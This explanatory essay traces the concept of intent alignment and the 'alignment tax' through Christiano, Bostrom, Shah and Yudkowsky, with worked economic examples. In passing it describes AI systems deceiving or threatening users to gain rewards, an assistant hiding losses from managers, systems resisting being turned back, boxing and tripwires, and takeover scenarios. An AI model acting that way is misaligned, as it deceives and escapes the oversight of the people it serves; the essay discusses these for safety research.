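# Intent alignment as one part of making AI go well, and the alignment tax that links it to policy

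## What "alignment" came to mean by 2018

AI alignment is research that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want from them. Writers have used the term in wider and narrower senses. The narrow sense goes back to Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), written while he was a researcher at OpenAI, and concerns only what a system is trying to do. How good the system is at doing it and what happens to a society that relies on such systems are separate questions. Christiano described these questions as parts of making AI go well in a 2019 talk, published as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020).

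The difficulty starts with how engineers build these systems. Programmers write each rule in an ordinary program, so when it misbehaves they can look for the faulty line. A modern AI system is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values. Engineers choose a measure of good performance, run the network on many examples, and use an algorithm to adjust the values in whichever direction improves the score. After enough of this, the network can answer questions or write code. But the engineers only selected for behavior that scored well, and nobody wrote down how the network does these tasks or wrote an aim into it.

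Different aims can produce the same behavior. Suppose a company trains an assistant on customers' ratings. A system that aims to solve customers' problems will score well, and so will one that aims at high ratings, and the two may act alike in every case that anyone checks. They will act differently later, when a flattering wrong answer gets a higher rating than a true one. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe* makes the general point that behavior leaves many details of a system's goals open, and also the stronger claim that systems made this way will pursue unintended goals by default. The problem doesn't depend on that forecast, because it is enough that a system could have the wrong aim and that people couldn't tell from its training score.

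Christiano used evolution as an example. Natural selection optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but that does not mean they are motivated to maximize it, as their invention of contraception shows. For the same reason, he argued, people should not infer a system's motives directly from its training objective.

### From "control" to "alignment"

The older name for all this was the control problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the question of how people could avoid disaster after building an AI much more capable than themselves. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom divided it into two principal-agent problems, the economist's term for problems that arise when one party relies on another to act for it. The first is between the sponsor of an AI project and its employees, who may not build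 what the sponsor asked for. Employers have always had this problem. The second is between the developers and the AI itself, and Bostrom thought that observing the AI's behavior would not be a sufficient safeguard against it.

Bostrom had two kinds of answers to the problem between developers and AI. Capability control limits what the AI can do. Developers might "box" it by restricting its contact with the outside world, or set tripwires that shut it down when it crosses some boundary. Motivation selection works on the AI's goals. John Danaher's summary of the chapter, *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), describes this as trying to ensure that the AI has "benevolent (or non-threatening)" motives. The reading-group guide notes that a boxed or weakened AI is less useful, so somebody less careful can overtake it with an unrestricted one. On that view, boxing does little more than provide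 extra time, although the guide acknowledges that this may be too pessimistic.

Christiano at first followed Bostrom and wrote about "AI control". Christiano (2016), in *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”*, ordered three terms from broadest to most specific. Safety covered every risk from AI. Control meant getting AI systems to try to do the right thing and not pursue a wrong one. Value alignment meant understanding how to build systems that share human preferences. By 2018 he was using "alignment" for something close to what he had called control in 2016.

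Christiano changed the word in 2017. Several people had told him they disliked "control problem", and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, suggested "AI alignment" in an email thread among a dozen or so people who often used these terms. Bensinger first proposed it as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem, then explained that he meant the part of that problem between humans and AI. Christiano had no strong feelings about terminology and accepted the suggestion.

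According to a staff member's later account, MIRI had introduced the term "alignment" together with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to replace "Friendly AI", a name that made the whole problem sound like a matter of giving machines nice values. MIRI's 2014 research agenda called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals, and Taylor et al. (2016), a later MIRI agenda, wrote about aligning machine-learning systems with their designers' intentions. Both uses are close to Christiano's. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, also defined alignment much more broadly, as the whole research topic of developing advanced machine intelligence so that running it produces good outcomes in the world. These senses never merged, and *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes Bensinger calling the term imperfect because it collides with Russell's "value alignment" and with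 Christiano's "intent alignment", the usual name now for the 2018 definition.

### The human assistant

The definition is that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do."

Christiano illustrated this with a human assistant who is doing their best for H. Such an assistant is aligned with H but can still make many mistakes. For example, the assistant might buy apples in the belief that H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges. Christiano used a distinction from philosophy to explain why he still counted this assistant as aligned. Read *de re*, "what H wants" means oranges, which the assistant is not trying to get. Christiano meant the *de dicto* reading, in which the phrase describes the assistant's own aim of getting whatever H wants.

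Suppose instead that the assistant knows H prefers oranges but buys apples anyway, because the grocer pays a commission on apples. H ends up with the same bag of fruit, but this assistant is not aligned. More information about H's tastes would not help, because the assistant already knows what H prefers. Christiano made the general point that better knowledge or ability makes an assistant better but not more aligned.

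An aligned assistant would also try to do what H wants when deciding whether to ask questions. Whether it should check about the fruit depends on how much the choice matters to H, how sure the assistant is, and how annoying the question would be. For example, if the wrong fruit would bother H ten times as much as an interruption, an assistant that is 80 percent confident in apples should ask, because guessing would on average bother H twice as much as asking. At 95 percent confidence, guessing would on average bother H half as much as asking, so the assistant should buy the apples. The assistant can also misjudge this, interrupting too often or too seldom, and still be aligned.

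The last item on Christiano's list of mistakes that an aligned assistant might make is building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. So an aligned system can still be unsafe under his definition, and a catastrophe would not prove that the system behind it had bad motives. The definition also leaves out the problem of working out which goals are right. An aligned system would try to figure that out, and like a person it might fail.

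Boxing also falls outside the definition, because a hostile system in a very secure box may be under control but isn't aligned. In the essay's postscript, Christiano described the control problem as coping with an AI whose preferences may differ from its operator's, and alignment as one approach to that problem, preventing the difference from arising.

This narrow meaning affects how to read Paul Christiano's estimate of a 10 percent risk. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the interviewer remarked that the estimate was lower than many other people's. Christiano answered that it covered the case in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that "wasn't even trying". He said it did not include all AI risk, or even most of what people normally worry about.

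Christiano called his own definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and he thought "what H wants" was even more troublesome. Asking whether a very weak system is aligned may not even make sense, for example if it can't recognize H or communicate with H. He expected that there was a more precise concept behind the definition, but thought researchers might not find it until they had made real progress on the problem.

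### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest, commented on the essay when it reappeared on a forum later in 2018. He read the definition as a proposal for dividing up the work.

Shah thought researchers had until then mostly divided the problem into two parts, first defining the behavior they want from an AI and then finding a way to obtain it. He called this definition-optimization. In its standard mathematical form, the definition is a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to every outcome *o*. The AI chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of P(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*). Everything the human wants has to be in *U*. In the fruit example, somebody has to make sure that *U* ranks oranges above apples before the optimization starts.

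Christiano's definition suggests a different division, which Shah called motivation-competence. Researchers first get a system that is trying to do what people want, and then make it competent enough to succeed. Under this division, nobody needs to know about the oranges in advance, because a system with the right motive has a reason to find out about them, and finding out is part of competence.

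Shah's case for the second division rested largely on how bad the mistakes could be. He thought the errors of a well-meaning but unskilled system were much less likely than a mistake in *U* to cause something like human extinction, though he granted Christiano's exception of a well-meaning system that builds an unaligned successor. The danger in *U* comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it, and a strong optimizer makes this worse. A hospital that scores itself on the length of its waiting list, for example, can improve the score by turning patients away. The harder a system searches for a high score, the more likely it is to find an outcome where the written function differs from what people want. Shah hoped that small flaws in motives would matter less, since a system with a slightly faulty wish to help might still accept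 correction and so move back toward what people want, but he admitted that this depends heavily on what "slightly" means.

He also argued from the example of human beings. We can easily picture a person who sincerely tries to help, but it is much harder to picture one who knows the best possible behavior for somebody else's goals, let alone one who can carry it out. Humans are therefore a sort of existence proof for motivation, but not for definition or optimization. Researchers had also been modelling AI systems as maximizers of expected utility for quite some time, with many negative results and few positive ones.

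Shah preferred the motivation-competence division, but he acknowledged that it is informal, while the older division has well-developed mathematics, and that hardly anyone had yet worked within it. He also expected many researchers to object that any sufficiently intelligent system will eventually look like a utility maximizer, which would bring back the old problems, but he didn't find this convincing. In a later review of the essay, he pointed to assistance games as a partial answer to the informality. These are mathematical models in which a machine doesn't know the human's goals, assigns a probability to each candidate goal, and learns more by interacting with the human. They formalize something like the assistant deciding whether to ask about fruit, though only in toy settings and under assumptions such as fixed human preferences.

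Christiano also sees the problem as urgent partly because of how much work people might hand over to AI. In a December 2021 podcast with Daniel Filan, he compared a misaligned AI to a bad employee and asked listeners to imagine ten bad employees for every human being, some of them in the armed forces. People who noticed the trouble might have no comparably efficient alternative, and the systems might be able to stop them from turning back, whereas an incompetent but willing workforce would not resist being replaced.

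In the 2018 essay he went further and called the problems his definition leaves out "much less urgent", but he took this back in the discussion underneath. He now thought it was bad to use a definition to settle research priorities, and it was not obvious to him that alignment mattered more than the problems he had excluded. He kept the category because the problems seemed different in kind and he wanted people to be able to compare them. Shah continued to defend the urgency claim. He argued that a well-motivated system would probably realize that it should help people understand their own values and avoid drastic and irreversible actions in the meantime. Others doubted that the urgent problems are all about motivation, and that dispute has continued since.

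### The alignment tax

Even if developers learn how to build a system with the right motives, it may cost more than one without them. *Alignment tax*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the alignment tax, or safety tax, as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. This cost can take forms other than money. Suppose an unaligned system completes 100 tasks a day on a given budget and the aligned version completes 90. The developer can accept the lower performance, rent about 11 percent more computing power to catch up (if output rises in proportion to it), or have engineers spend another few months closing the gap, which adds labor and delay.

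If the alignment tax is zero, the aligned system costs no more and works just as well, so even a developer who cares nothing for safety has no reason to release the unaligned one, provided the developer can tell which is which. If alignment removes all of the system's performance, it is impossible in practice, even if it is possible in theory, and the only choice is between an unaligned system and no system at all. Most people who use the term expect the tax to fall between these extremes, where the outcome depends on both how large it is and whether developers will accept it.

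Technical research can reduce the tax. Getting developers to pay what remains is a task for governance, which here includes more than government. AISafety.info's *What is AI safety?* describes AI policy and governance as setting up institutions and mechanisms that cause major actors, such as AI companies and national governments, to adopt good safety practices. Laws, treaties, agreements between rival companies, and rules that a company imposes on itself can all do this. Persuading a single developer counts too, but a developer who pays alone may fall behind competitors who don't, which is why the encyclopedia entry also lists coordination among groups as a way to get the tax paid.

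## Before the talk: how much costlier safe AI might be, 2015 to 2017

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the 2019 talk. Around 2015 Christiano wrote an essay about how much more a safe AI system might cost than an unsafe one, and how large a difference society could handle. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an argument about how much longer a safe system would take to build. Neither used the word "tax". Both gave numbers, but these were guesses because nobody had built the kind of AI they had in mind.

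### Efficiency and safety

In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, Christiano divided approaches to the control problem into two kinds. Technical approaches make AI both efficient and safe, and social approaches keep people from using AI that is efficient but unsafe. He thought any solution needs some of each, and that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

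An efficient system, in his sense, is as cheap and effective at its tasks as anything else people could build with the available technology. He measured efficiency by comparing a system's cost with the cost of the most efficient system that can do the same task. If the cheapest system does a job for $90 and the safe one does it for $100, the safe one is 90 percent efficient, which leaves an efficiency gap of 10 percent. (Christiano wrote the ratio the other way up, but his percentages only make sense this way.)

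A safe system applies its efforts as its users would want. In particular, when it makes money or gains influence, the users keep effective control over most of what it gains. Christiano measured safety as the share of a system's output that the user can expect to capture, with the rest going toward other ends. Many futurists, he noted, expected systems to be either almost entirely safe or almost entirely unsafe, but he thought his measure could handle such cases. For example, a system with a 95 percent chance of leaving everything to its user and a 5 percent chance of leaving nothing has a safety of 95 percent. His measure concerns results, whereas his 2018 definition of alignment concerns what a system is trying to do.

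In the simplest version of his model, the user's return is efficiency × safety × the output the cheapest system would produce for the same money. Suppose a budget buys 100 units of output from the cheapest system. A perfectly safe system with 90 percent efficiency gives the user 90 units, while an unsafe system with full efficiency and 95 percent safety gives the user 95, so a user who cares only about their own return will choose the unsafe one. A wide efficiency gap gives people a reason to accept very unsafe systems. If the safe system is only 10 percent efficient, the same user is better off with a fully efficient system that diverts 80 of every 100 units, because they keep 20 units instead of 10.

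Christiano listed reasons besides self-interest why people might use an unsafe AI system. Some might share the values it pursues, or value the spread of intelligence for its own sake. Others might use it because someone who shares its values subsidizes them.

He also expected safety methods that depend on human labor to become relatively more expensive. Suppose a person's check adds $1 to a task that an AI does for $9. The checked system is then 90 percent efficient. If the AI's own cost falls to 10 cents and the check still costs $1, efficiency drops to about 9 percent. Christiano concluded that in the long run an efficient system must require almost no human labor.

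### How the gap compounds

An efficiency gap between safe and unsafe AI matters more over time if people reinvest what they earn. People who use unsafe AI get more from each dollar, so they have more to reinvest and their resources grow faster than those of people who stay with safe systems. Because part of what unsafe systems produce goes to ends that no user chose, humans gradually lose their share of influence.

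Christiano estimated that, in the current world, a tenfold boost in productivity would increase relative influence 30-fold to 1,000-fold per decade, depending on whether one starts from average economic growth or from the returns on other capital investments. He did not show his working, but rates reconstructed for this report, 3.5 percent annual growth and 7 percent annual returns, give similar numbers. Ten times 3.5 percent is 35 percent, and ten years of continuous growth at that rate multiplies resources by e^3.5, or about 33. Ten times 7 percent is 70 percent, which gives e^7, or about 1,100.

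Those figures describe how much the unsafe investor's resources grow, but everybody else's grow too. Relative to a safe investor who earns the ordinary 3.5 or 7 percent, the gain is about 23-fold or 540-fold. An unsafe investor who starts with a thousandth of the world's resources ends the decade with about 2 percent of them in the slower case and about 35 percent in the faster one. This is why Christiano thought that even a very small amount of unsafe investment could soon become a major influence on the world, unless society responded strongly.

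The same calculation gives very different results for smaller gaps:

| Efficiency of safe systems | Productivity advantage of unsafe systems | Relative gain in ten years, 3.5% base | Relative gain in ten years, 7% base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.11 times | 1.04 times | 1.08 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 23 times | 540 times |

With a 10 percent gap, unsafe investors would need roughly 90 to 180 years to double their relative position, which leaves a lot of time for laws to catch up. At 1 percent efficiency, the formula gives a relative gain of a factor of about a quadrillion in ten years. No real economy could produce that gain, so the result means only that people with safe systems would lose almost at once.

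Multiplying a growth rate by ten is the doubtful step. A machine that does the same job for a tenth of the cost makes its owner richer, but it does not necessarily make the owner's wealth grow ten times as fast every year from then on. That would require the owner to keep finding equally profitable uses for a rapidly growing fortune, and competitors to fail to copy the machine. A company that could write software at a tenth of the usual cost would eventually run short of customers, and it would still pay ordinary prices for land. So the estimate of 30 to 1,000 could be far too high.

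The calculation could be too reassuring about small gaps. If two companies sell the same service at almost no profit, and one can provide it 10 percent more cheaply, the other may lose all its customers within a year. Christiano called his model crude and warned against getting attached to conclusions that are very sensitive to it. The 30-to-1,000 figure is one such conclusion. The more general point, that a large advantage compounds into a large shift of influence, depends only on some reinvestment and some time.

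### Which gap society could handle

Christiano thought that society had a good chance of handling a 10 percent efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems, but that it was pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold one. In his model, a rule that makes users of unsafe AI lose a tenth of their output cancels a 10 percent gap. To cancel a tenfold gap, the rule would have to make them lose nine-tenths of their output, and people would try very hard to get around such a rule.

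He had a broad range of social solutions in mind:

- AI researchers could coordinate to develop and distribute safe AI in preference to unsafe AI.
- States could agree to restrict unsafe AI, or to seize resources controlled by unsafe AI and by people sympathetic to it.
- One especially safety-conscious project could do most of the development. It would need a large enough lead to afford safe but inefficient AI, and it would have to keep that lead indefinitely or until somebody built AI that was both safe and efficient.

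He was skeptical of most of these, especially the draconian measures that a very large gap would require, but he expected some informal coordination once its benefits became clear. Engineers would rather work on projects they see as good for humanity, which would make unsafe projects slightly harder to run and the best safe systems slightly better than they would otherwise be. He thought this could cover small gaps, but was unsure how things would go with large ones.

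He compared the international problem to nuclear disarmament and said he would be surprised if states managed to block unsafe AI that was many times more efficient than safe AI. If unsafe AI was only modestly more efficient, states might not need an international agreement. The most efficient jurisdictions could act alone, because their rules would only have to make unsafe projects slightly harder, and a developer would lose more by moving elsewhere than by following the rules.

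Christiano therefore advised technical researchers to aim high. Raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10 to 90 percent is worth more than raising it from 1 to 10 percent, or from 0.001 to 1 percent, because it shrinks the gap from a size society probably can't handle to one it probably can. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose society's chance of coping is 1 percent when safe systems are 1 percent efficient, 10 percent when they are 10 percent efficient, and 70 percent when they are 90 percent efficient. Raising efficiency from 1 to 10 percent then adds 9 percentage points to that chance, while raising it from 10 to 90 percent adds 60.

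Christiano also thought researchers did not need to focus on reaching 100 percent. This view is harder to derive from the model. With the same invented numbers, closing the last tenth of the gap could add as many as 30 points, far more than the step from 1 to 10. His advice makes sense if "a good chance" means something like 95 percent, or if the last tenth is very hard to get. The comparison also doesn't account for difficulty. If going from 10 to 90 percent takes more than about seven times as much work as going from 1 to 10, each hour of research in this example does more good on the easier step.

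Christiano offered little evidence for either threshold beyond the comparison with disarmament, but history could provide some. If states had kept a technology out of use for decades even though it was ten times cheaper than the alternatives, that would suggest society can handle a larger gap than he thought. If they had repeatedly failed to enforce safety rules that cost companies only a few percent, that would suggest a 10 percent gap is too large.

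In a postscript, Christiano considered a very fast takeoff, which he didn't think was very likely. In this scenario, AI goes from something nobody cares about to radically superhuman within days or weeks, while the rest of the world changes at its usual pace. The first developers might then take over the world before anybody caught up. Christiano called this an easy social solution, since they would have no competitors left to undercut them, although elsewhere in the essay he doubted that such a takeover was feasible or desirable. A fast takeoff would also lower the bar for technical work. A safe AI that is a tenth as efficient might need ten weeks to take over the world instead of one, which is fine unless a rival is only a few weeks behind. People who expect a fast takeoff should therefore care more about getting safe systems from 0.001 to 10 percent efficiency, which may be all they need.

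### Keeping the gap small as AI improves

A method of controlling AI that requires little sacrifice today may require much more as AI improves. Christiano addressed this in *Scalable AI control*, an essay also on Arbital that Taylor and colleagues date to December 5, 2015. He described his goal as minimizing the gap between how well AI systems can serve our values and how well they can pursue other values. He called a method of control scalable if it keeps working as AI improves.

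One of his examples of a method that does not scale was training a self-driving car to copy a human driver. A person takes hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, so a perfect copy would take just as long. A car trained directly on the goals of driving, such as avoiding crashes and arriving quickly, could react without that delay. Better learning algorithms would keep improving that car but would never make the copy much better than a person, so choosing the copy would sacrifice more and more performance.

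Safety can also be lost. Christiano imagined a system that learns from rewards its user gives by pressing a button. This works while the system is weak. But once it is a world-class party planner, the user can no longer tell an excellent plan from one that merely looks excellent, and the system will learn to produce the second kind. It may also find that deceiving or threatening the user is a good way to get more rewards.

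Christiano wrote that a technique "would seem great" even if it made future AI systems 1 percent harder to deploy, or took a fixed amount of work for each new problem. He was worried about techniques that would need insights nobody has had yet, or extra work that is large compared with all of AI research. Taylor and colleagues cited his essay in their 2016 agenda and also warned that if alignment techniques can't scale with intelligence, large gaps will open between what people can do safely with AI and what they can do efficiently.

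By January 2017, Christiano had turned this into a research target. In slides also titled *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), he proposed taking as the benchmark whatever kind of AI works, and looking for an "aligned analog" that is nearly as efficient and stays so as the ingredients improve. Each kind of AI is then a separate problem. He attempted this for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. An expert trains a weak agent, the two work together and think for longer to find better decisions, and the process repeats. Among other problems, he still had to work out how the pair could outperform the agent and remain aligned. If researchers failed to find an aligned analog, there would be an incentive to "skimp" on alignment. That would leave a legal and political problem, whose difficulty would depend on how close they had come.

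The figures of 10 percent and tenfold describe what society could do about a gap if one existed, and are not estimates of its size. In the 2015 essay, Christiano guessed that doing nothing at all would turn out to be enough, because by the time people are good at building AI that does anything, they will also be good at building AI that does what they want. He saw his work on the problem as only partly a hedge, and compared it to designing safety features for a car that is still on the drawing board. Even if the finished car is bound to have every reasonable precaution, it is still the engineer's job to think of those precautions.

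### Yudkowsky's claim about development time

In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) predicted that aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly the breadth of ability that people have) would take significantly longer to build than unaligned AGI. He was addressing people who doubted this but already seemed to accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence can have almost any goal, so making an AI smarter does not by itself give it good goals.

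Yudkowsky compared two projects with the same knowledge of how to make AI capable and similar computing resources. The responsible project hurries where it can but is careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent, and it builds an aligned advanced AI. The reckless project cuts every possible corner and builds an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on it. He claimed that the responsible project would ordinarily need at least 50 percent more serial time than the reckless one, or two years more, whichever is less. Serial time is calendar time, which hiring more people can't always shorten.

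If the reckless project takes *T* years, the responsible one takes at least *T* plus the smaller of *T*/2 and 2. A one-year project becomes at least eighteen months, and a four-year project at least six years. Beyond four years, the minimum delay stays at two years, so a ten-year project becomes at least twelve, only 20 percent longer. With just this minimum delay, the chance of success may be little better than one in four.

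On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky argued mostly from ordinary engineering. He thought a project normally takes at least 50 percent longer if it must meet even one of several strong demands, such as safety of any kind, reliable behavior in new situations that nobody can test in advance, or never failing catastrophically. An aligned AGI has to meet several such demands at once. A space probe needs extra checking because nobody can repair it after launch. Most of the cost of a rocket, he wrote, is in having it not explode. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. Surgeons probably need at least 50 percent longer to operate on people than they would to operate on large plants of similar complexity if killing a tenth of the plants were acceptable.

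He also listed what might take up the time in an AGI project:

- Programmers would let the AI improve only those parts of itself that are small and fairly safe, and would have to build by hand what a reckless project gets from the AI's self-improvement.
- They would build tools for looking inside the system and monitoring it, possibly including a separate AI, trained on different data, to inspect the main one.
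- In parts of the system that people have to trust, they could not simply put in an enormous neural network that nobody understands.
- They could not rent computers from Amazon, because they would not trust an outside company with the code or want the AI close to the internet.
- People would have to review major events, which would limit how fast the system could run.
- Before acting, the AI would have a long conversation with its programmers about what it expects to happen.
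- When something strange happened, the team would stop and find out why instead of trying patches until the system seemed to run again.

Yudkowsky did not think his case depended on this particular list. He expected that any concrete plan for alignment would include some list of extra work, and that one of the important items would turn out to be much harder than expected. Since nobody knows in advance which part of the system will nearly fail, the project has to overbuild all of it. The Space Shuttle's engineers could not have reinforced only the O-rings, the seals that behaved unexpectedly, because they did not know those would be the problem. He added that people are bad at planning for unexpected difficulties. In an experiment he recalled, students gave the same estimates for the average case as for the best case, and the actual outcome was usually slightly worse than their worst case.

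The analogies are good evidence that reliability takes more money or labor, but the claim is about calendar time, which several of them don't measure. NASA can pay 100 times as much per line of code without taking 100 times as long, since many reviewers can work in parallel. Most of the comparisons are also Yudkowsky's own impressions, which he presented as such, and he put a question mark after the one about nuclear and coal power plants.

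A bigger difficulty is that Yudkowsky's baseline is a reckless project. Even a careless rocket company wants its rockets not to explode, so it does much of the same engineering as a careful one. If AI companies need their systems to be reliable in order to sell them, they will do some of the work on Yudkowsky's list whether or not they care about catastrophe. A careful company will then need less extra time compared with its actual rivals than compared with his reckless project. Yudkowsky could reply that his reckless project doesn't need a useful product, because an unaligned superintelligence can be extremely capable without being of any use to its builders. That defends his claim as stated, but makes it less relevant to a race between companies that all want something they can sell. If, as Christiano optimistically guesses, people can only make AI useful by learning to make it do what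 they want, careful projects lose hardly any time.

Nobody can settle this by experiment, because that would require building an unaligned superintelligence. Developers' records of how long alignment work delayed each system would be the closest substitute, and the alignment taxes that researchers have measured in language models since 2021 are a partial one. Yudkowsky was talking about the ordinary case, so a single fast and careful project would not refute him, but a series of them would if their systems were powerful enough to need the precautions he listed.

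A delay and an efficiency gap also do different kinds of harm. Suppose unsafe AI arrives first and makes its owners ten times as productive as everyone else. At the growth rates used above, their relative position improves by a factor of about 1.9 to 3.5 in two years. If an equally efficient aligned system then appears, the gap stops widening, whereas a lasting difference in efficiency would keep widening it. If takeoff lasts weeks, a two-year delay is worse than an efficiency gap, because the careful project would already have lost by the time it arrived, while running at a tenth of the speed would set it back nine weeks.

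*Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a post built around a list from July 2017, argues that because safe AI takes extra time to develop, avoiding disaster requires a highly safety-conscious group with enough of a resource advantage to hope to reach AGI with more than a year to spare, and enough secrecy not to lose that lead at once. The list gives ways such a group might use up the time. Its writer later called it narrow and obviously the work of one person, and worried that readers would mistake a few similar examples for most of the ways a lead could disappear.

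## The 2019 talk: three problems and two ways to deal with the tax

Christiano brought these ideas together in a talk at EA Global 2019, a conference of the effective altruism movement. He worked on OpenAI's safety team at the time (Bergal, 2019, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*). That October he posted the talk's main slide online as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). He wanted to show how intent alignment fits into making AI go well, and how his own work fits into intent alignment. He often wished people were clearer about some of these distinctions.

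The slide is a tree with "make AI go well" at the top, where each branch divides a problem into smaller ones. Christiano highlighted the boxes in which he spent most of his time. Shah summarized the talk in the Alignment Newsletter in April 2020, going through the tree level by level:

| Problem | Parts | Where Christiano worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making AI go well | Alignment; competence; coping with impacts | Alignment |
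| Alignment | Paying the alignment tax; reducing it | Reducing it |
| Reducing the tax | Advancing alignable algorithms; making existing algorithms alignable | Making existing algorithms alignable |
| Kinds of algorithm | Learning; planning; deduction | Learning |
| Aligning learning | Outer alignment (finding the right training objective); inner alignment (getting a system that pursues it) | Mostly outer alignment |
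| Outer alignment | Learning from a teacher; going beyond the teacher | Going beyond the teacher |
| Going beyond the teacher | Extrapolating; inferring what people value; building a better teacher | Building a better teacher |

### Alignment, competence and impacts

Suppose a bicycle manufacturer wants an AI assistant to run its purchasing. One assistant costs $1 million a year but is misaligned. It tries to win the managers' approval, so it hides the loss when a deal goes badly. An aligned assistant, which tries to buy what the company wants, does the same amount of work for $1.3 million.

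The aligned assistant might still misread a catalog and order 10,000 wheels in the wrong size, which would be a failure of competence. Christiano also counted a good understanding of humans as part of competence, along with most work on reliability and robustness (performing well in unfamiliar conditions).

An aligned assistant that never makes a mistake can still cause problems. The company's purchasing clerks may lose their jobs. If every manufacturer has such an assistant, the assistants may compete for aluminum in a way that leaves all the owners worse off. Problems like these, which arise between many people and many AI systems, belong under coping with impacts.

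Competence already gets a lot of attention. The company will notice the wrong wheels and complain, and the developer will want to fix the problem. Most AI research aims to make systems more capable, so one more researcher adds little. Greater ability also makes an unaligned system more dangerous. Shah (2019), in *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, broadly agreed with the emphasis on alignment. He hoped that a powerful system with the right motives would check with people before taking unusual, irreversible actions, which would make it less important for its other abilities to be reliable.

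If Shah is right, the most important kinds of competence in the long run are those this checking depends on. The system has to recognize when an action is irreversible and know enough about people to see that they might object. For example, an assistant that can't tell a trial order from a ten-year contract won't ask about the contract. Skill at aligning other AI systems also matters, because a well-meaning assistant could build an unaligned one, as in Christiano's example.

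The same issue of Shah's newsletter covered an accident caused by a failure of competence, not bad motives. A self-driving Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street with a bicycle. The car's sensors could have detected her, but Uber's software did not account for jaywalkers, and whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier movements to predict its path. Uber had also turned off Volvo's built-in safety features and programmed a one-second delay before braking because it worried about false alarms. Uber had a commercial reason to fix these problems and did so after the crash, but fixing problems afterwards doesn't help if the first serious mistake is one that nobody can recover from.

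Shah noticed that Christiano's diagram has a tax only under alignment. He guessed that coping with impacts had none for lack of space, since he expected that branch to need extra work too, though perhaps not technical work. Leaving competence untaxed makes sense if customers will pay for a more capable product, because developers then have a reason to do the work anyway. The braking delay doesn't fit this explanation well. Uber expected faster braking to make the car worse in ordinary traffic, so it chose a smoother ride over a safer one. Although nobody would call the car unaligned, that choice looks a lot like refusing to pay a tax.

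### The word "tax"

People usually credit Yudkowsky with the idea of an alignment tax and Christiano with popularizing the term. "Tax" is a metaphor here for both the delay that Yudkowsky wrote about in 2017 and Christiano's efficiency gap.

Machine-learning researchers later used "alignment tax" more narrowly. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) defines it as the drop in performance on other language tasks that comes with training a model to give answers people prefer. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses it for the way training a model toward one value also changes how it acts on other values.

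Neither measurement would be enough for the bicycle company to make its choice. A model might keep its scores on language tests because its training only taught it to sound agreeable. Its tax would be zero in the narrow sense, but the tax for an aligned system would still be unknown.

### Paying the tax

The bicycle company's alignment tax is $300,000 a year. Suppose the managers know that the cheap assistant's hidden losses come to about $100,000 a year. They would then pay at most about $100,000 extra for the aligned one out of self-interest. The company chooses the aligned assistant when *T* ≤ *W*, where *T* is the tax and *W* is the most it is willing to pay. People who work on paying the tax try to raise *W*, and people who work on reducing it try to lower *T*.

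Persuading a single actor is one way to raise *W*. If somebody convinces the managers that an economy run by such cheap assistants could end badly for everyone, they might accept another $50,000. But they would still worry that a rival would buy the cheap assistant and undercut them. Coordination deals with that worry. If all the bicycle makers agree to use aligned assistants, the managers might accept a further $100,000, because their main competitors would have the same expense. Together, these would bring *W* to $250,000, which is still not enough.

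Shah's summary gives the 2018 OpenAI Charter as an example of an agreement that makes coordination easier. In it, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. That would give the leading project more time to be careful. But this is one company's promise about its own behavior, so it reassures competitors only as far as they believe it.

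Willingness to pay can also change as AI improves. In 2019, Christiano thought there wasn't good evidence for confident pessimism about AI. So, as Bergal reported, he did not assume that people who were unworried then would still be unworried when AI was closer to human level. If he was right, *W* in 2019 was a poor guide to what developers would accept later. *W* could also rise too late, after companies have come to depend on the cheap assistants.

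Money for alignment only helps if it reaches systems that really are aligned. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) has a mathematical model in which selection favors full alignment when *rB* ≥ *c*, where *c* is the cost of alignment, *B* is the reward people offer for it, and *r* falls as they get worse at directing the reward to aligned systems. Suppose customers offer a premium of $400,000 for an aligned assistant, but are fooled often enough that *r* is one half. Alignment then earns its developer only $200,000 on average, which doesn't cover a cost of $300,000. If *r* were three quarters, the developer would break even.

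Shah also pointed out that policy appears in two places in the tree, under paying the tax and under coping with impacts. A law requiring companies to use aligned assistants makes them pay the tax. Retraining the purchasing clerks helps society cope, and they would need it even if the tax were zero.

Better coordination can often help in both places. Shah's example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first declined to release in full because it feared misuse. He thought the concerns about publishing it had given researchers a chance to develop ways of detecting machine-written text and to coordinate on when not to release a model. He counted the first as paying a technical tax and the second as handling impacts. One could easily sort them the other way round, since detectors help the public cope with fake text and a developer who holds back a model is giving something up for safety.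 So the two places for policy are probably less separate in practice than on the slide.

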